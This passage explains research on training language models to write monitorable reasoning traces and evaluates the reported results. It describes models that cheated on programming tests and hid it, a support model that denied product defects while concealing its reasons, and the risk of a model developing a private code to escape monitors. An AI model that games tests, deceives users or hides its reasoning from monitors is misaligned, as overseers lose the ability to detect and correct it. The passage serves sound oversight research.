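OpenAI therefore evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests for this property. In practice, monitorability is a held-out measure as long as OpenAI doesn't use the results as a reward.

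### Training traces to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train models to write monitorable traces. Their method rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows. It uses no monitor's feedback, to avoid teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

In information theory, the quantity is conditional mutual information: how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the question already reveals. To estimate it, the model writes a group of traces and outputs for the same question. The reward for each trace is

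(1 / output length) × log(P_own / P_average)

where P_own is the probability of the output given its own trace, and P_average is the average probability of that same output across all the traces in the group.

In the earlier example, two of the four traces about 91 end in "prime" and two in "not prime". If each trace makes its own conclusion 95% likely, the average probability of either answer is 0.5, and every trace gets a reward of log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64, counting the answer as one token. If a vague trace that leaves both answers equally likely and happens to end in "prime" replaces the one about odd numbers, the vague trace gets only about 0.25, the lowest reward in the group.

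The digit-sum trace scores the same as the factorization in both cases, because each predicts its answer equally well. The objective therefore only makes the reasoning more useful for predicting what the model will do, and doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound or whether people would prefer it.

The training method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so improvement has to come from the others. It limits how far the output for a given trace can move from what the original model would have written. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by developing a private code, in which ordinary-looking traces take on new meanings that only it can use.

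### Results on damaged and ordinary models

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether the method could repair models whose traces had become less informative. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that often cheated on programming tests and hid it. A monitor that saw only the trace tried to identify the cheating.

| | Before | Full method | Without the limit on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
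| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating solutions flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other solutions flagged by mistake | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

After the model was trained with the full method, the monitor still missed most of its cheating. But undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less. Reducing cheating wasn't the direct aim of the training, and the reward didn't depend on whether the code worked. Another experiment suggests that the model moved towards traces that had already led to correct code before the training.

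In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. Training reduced explicit denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a defect. The monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining deceptive cases, up from 39.5%. The repair was incomplete, since the model had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases before it learned to conceal them.

Anwar and colleagues also shortened GPT-OSS-120B's traces, which removed some of the steps a monitor might need. A judge model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. With the same settings, it recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. Both of these figures are less than half, so they don't support the abstract's claim that the method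 recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. The losses were also small, and 56% of the GPQA loss is less than 0.2 points.

The results most relevant to ordinary training come from models that nobody had damaged first. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors predicted from part of a trace whether a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model would give an unsafe response. Their balanced accuracy (50% is chance) rose by 3 to 11 points after training, with one monitor going from 60.5% to 70.2% on HarmBench. Unsafe responses became less common on two benchmarks and stayed about as common on the third.

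These tests provide stronger evidence than measuring the training reward again would have, because the reward didn't use any monitor or safety label. They still rely on language models to read the traces, and Anwar and colleagues didn't report whether people found the model's behavior easier to predict.

There is weaker evidence that the traces had more influence on the answers. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer. On GPQA, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the 95% intervals overlap almost entirely. The average trace also grew from 71 to 115 sentences, so it had more chances to contain such a passage.

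A model can make its trace informative simply by writing out the whole answer in it first. The limit on outputs wouldn't prevent this, because the original model would probably repeat such a draft too. The draft could help a monitor that sees only the trace, but it would add little for one that also sees the output. The tests with partial traces partly guard against this explanation, since they measure what a monitor can predict before the trace is finished.

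Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its trace. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its trace after accounting for length. They haven't shown that the method works on concealment that arises naturally in stronger models, or that the gains survive further training. A developer who applied the method before the main reinforcement learning run would have to measure monitorability again after that run.
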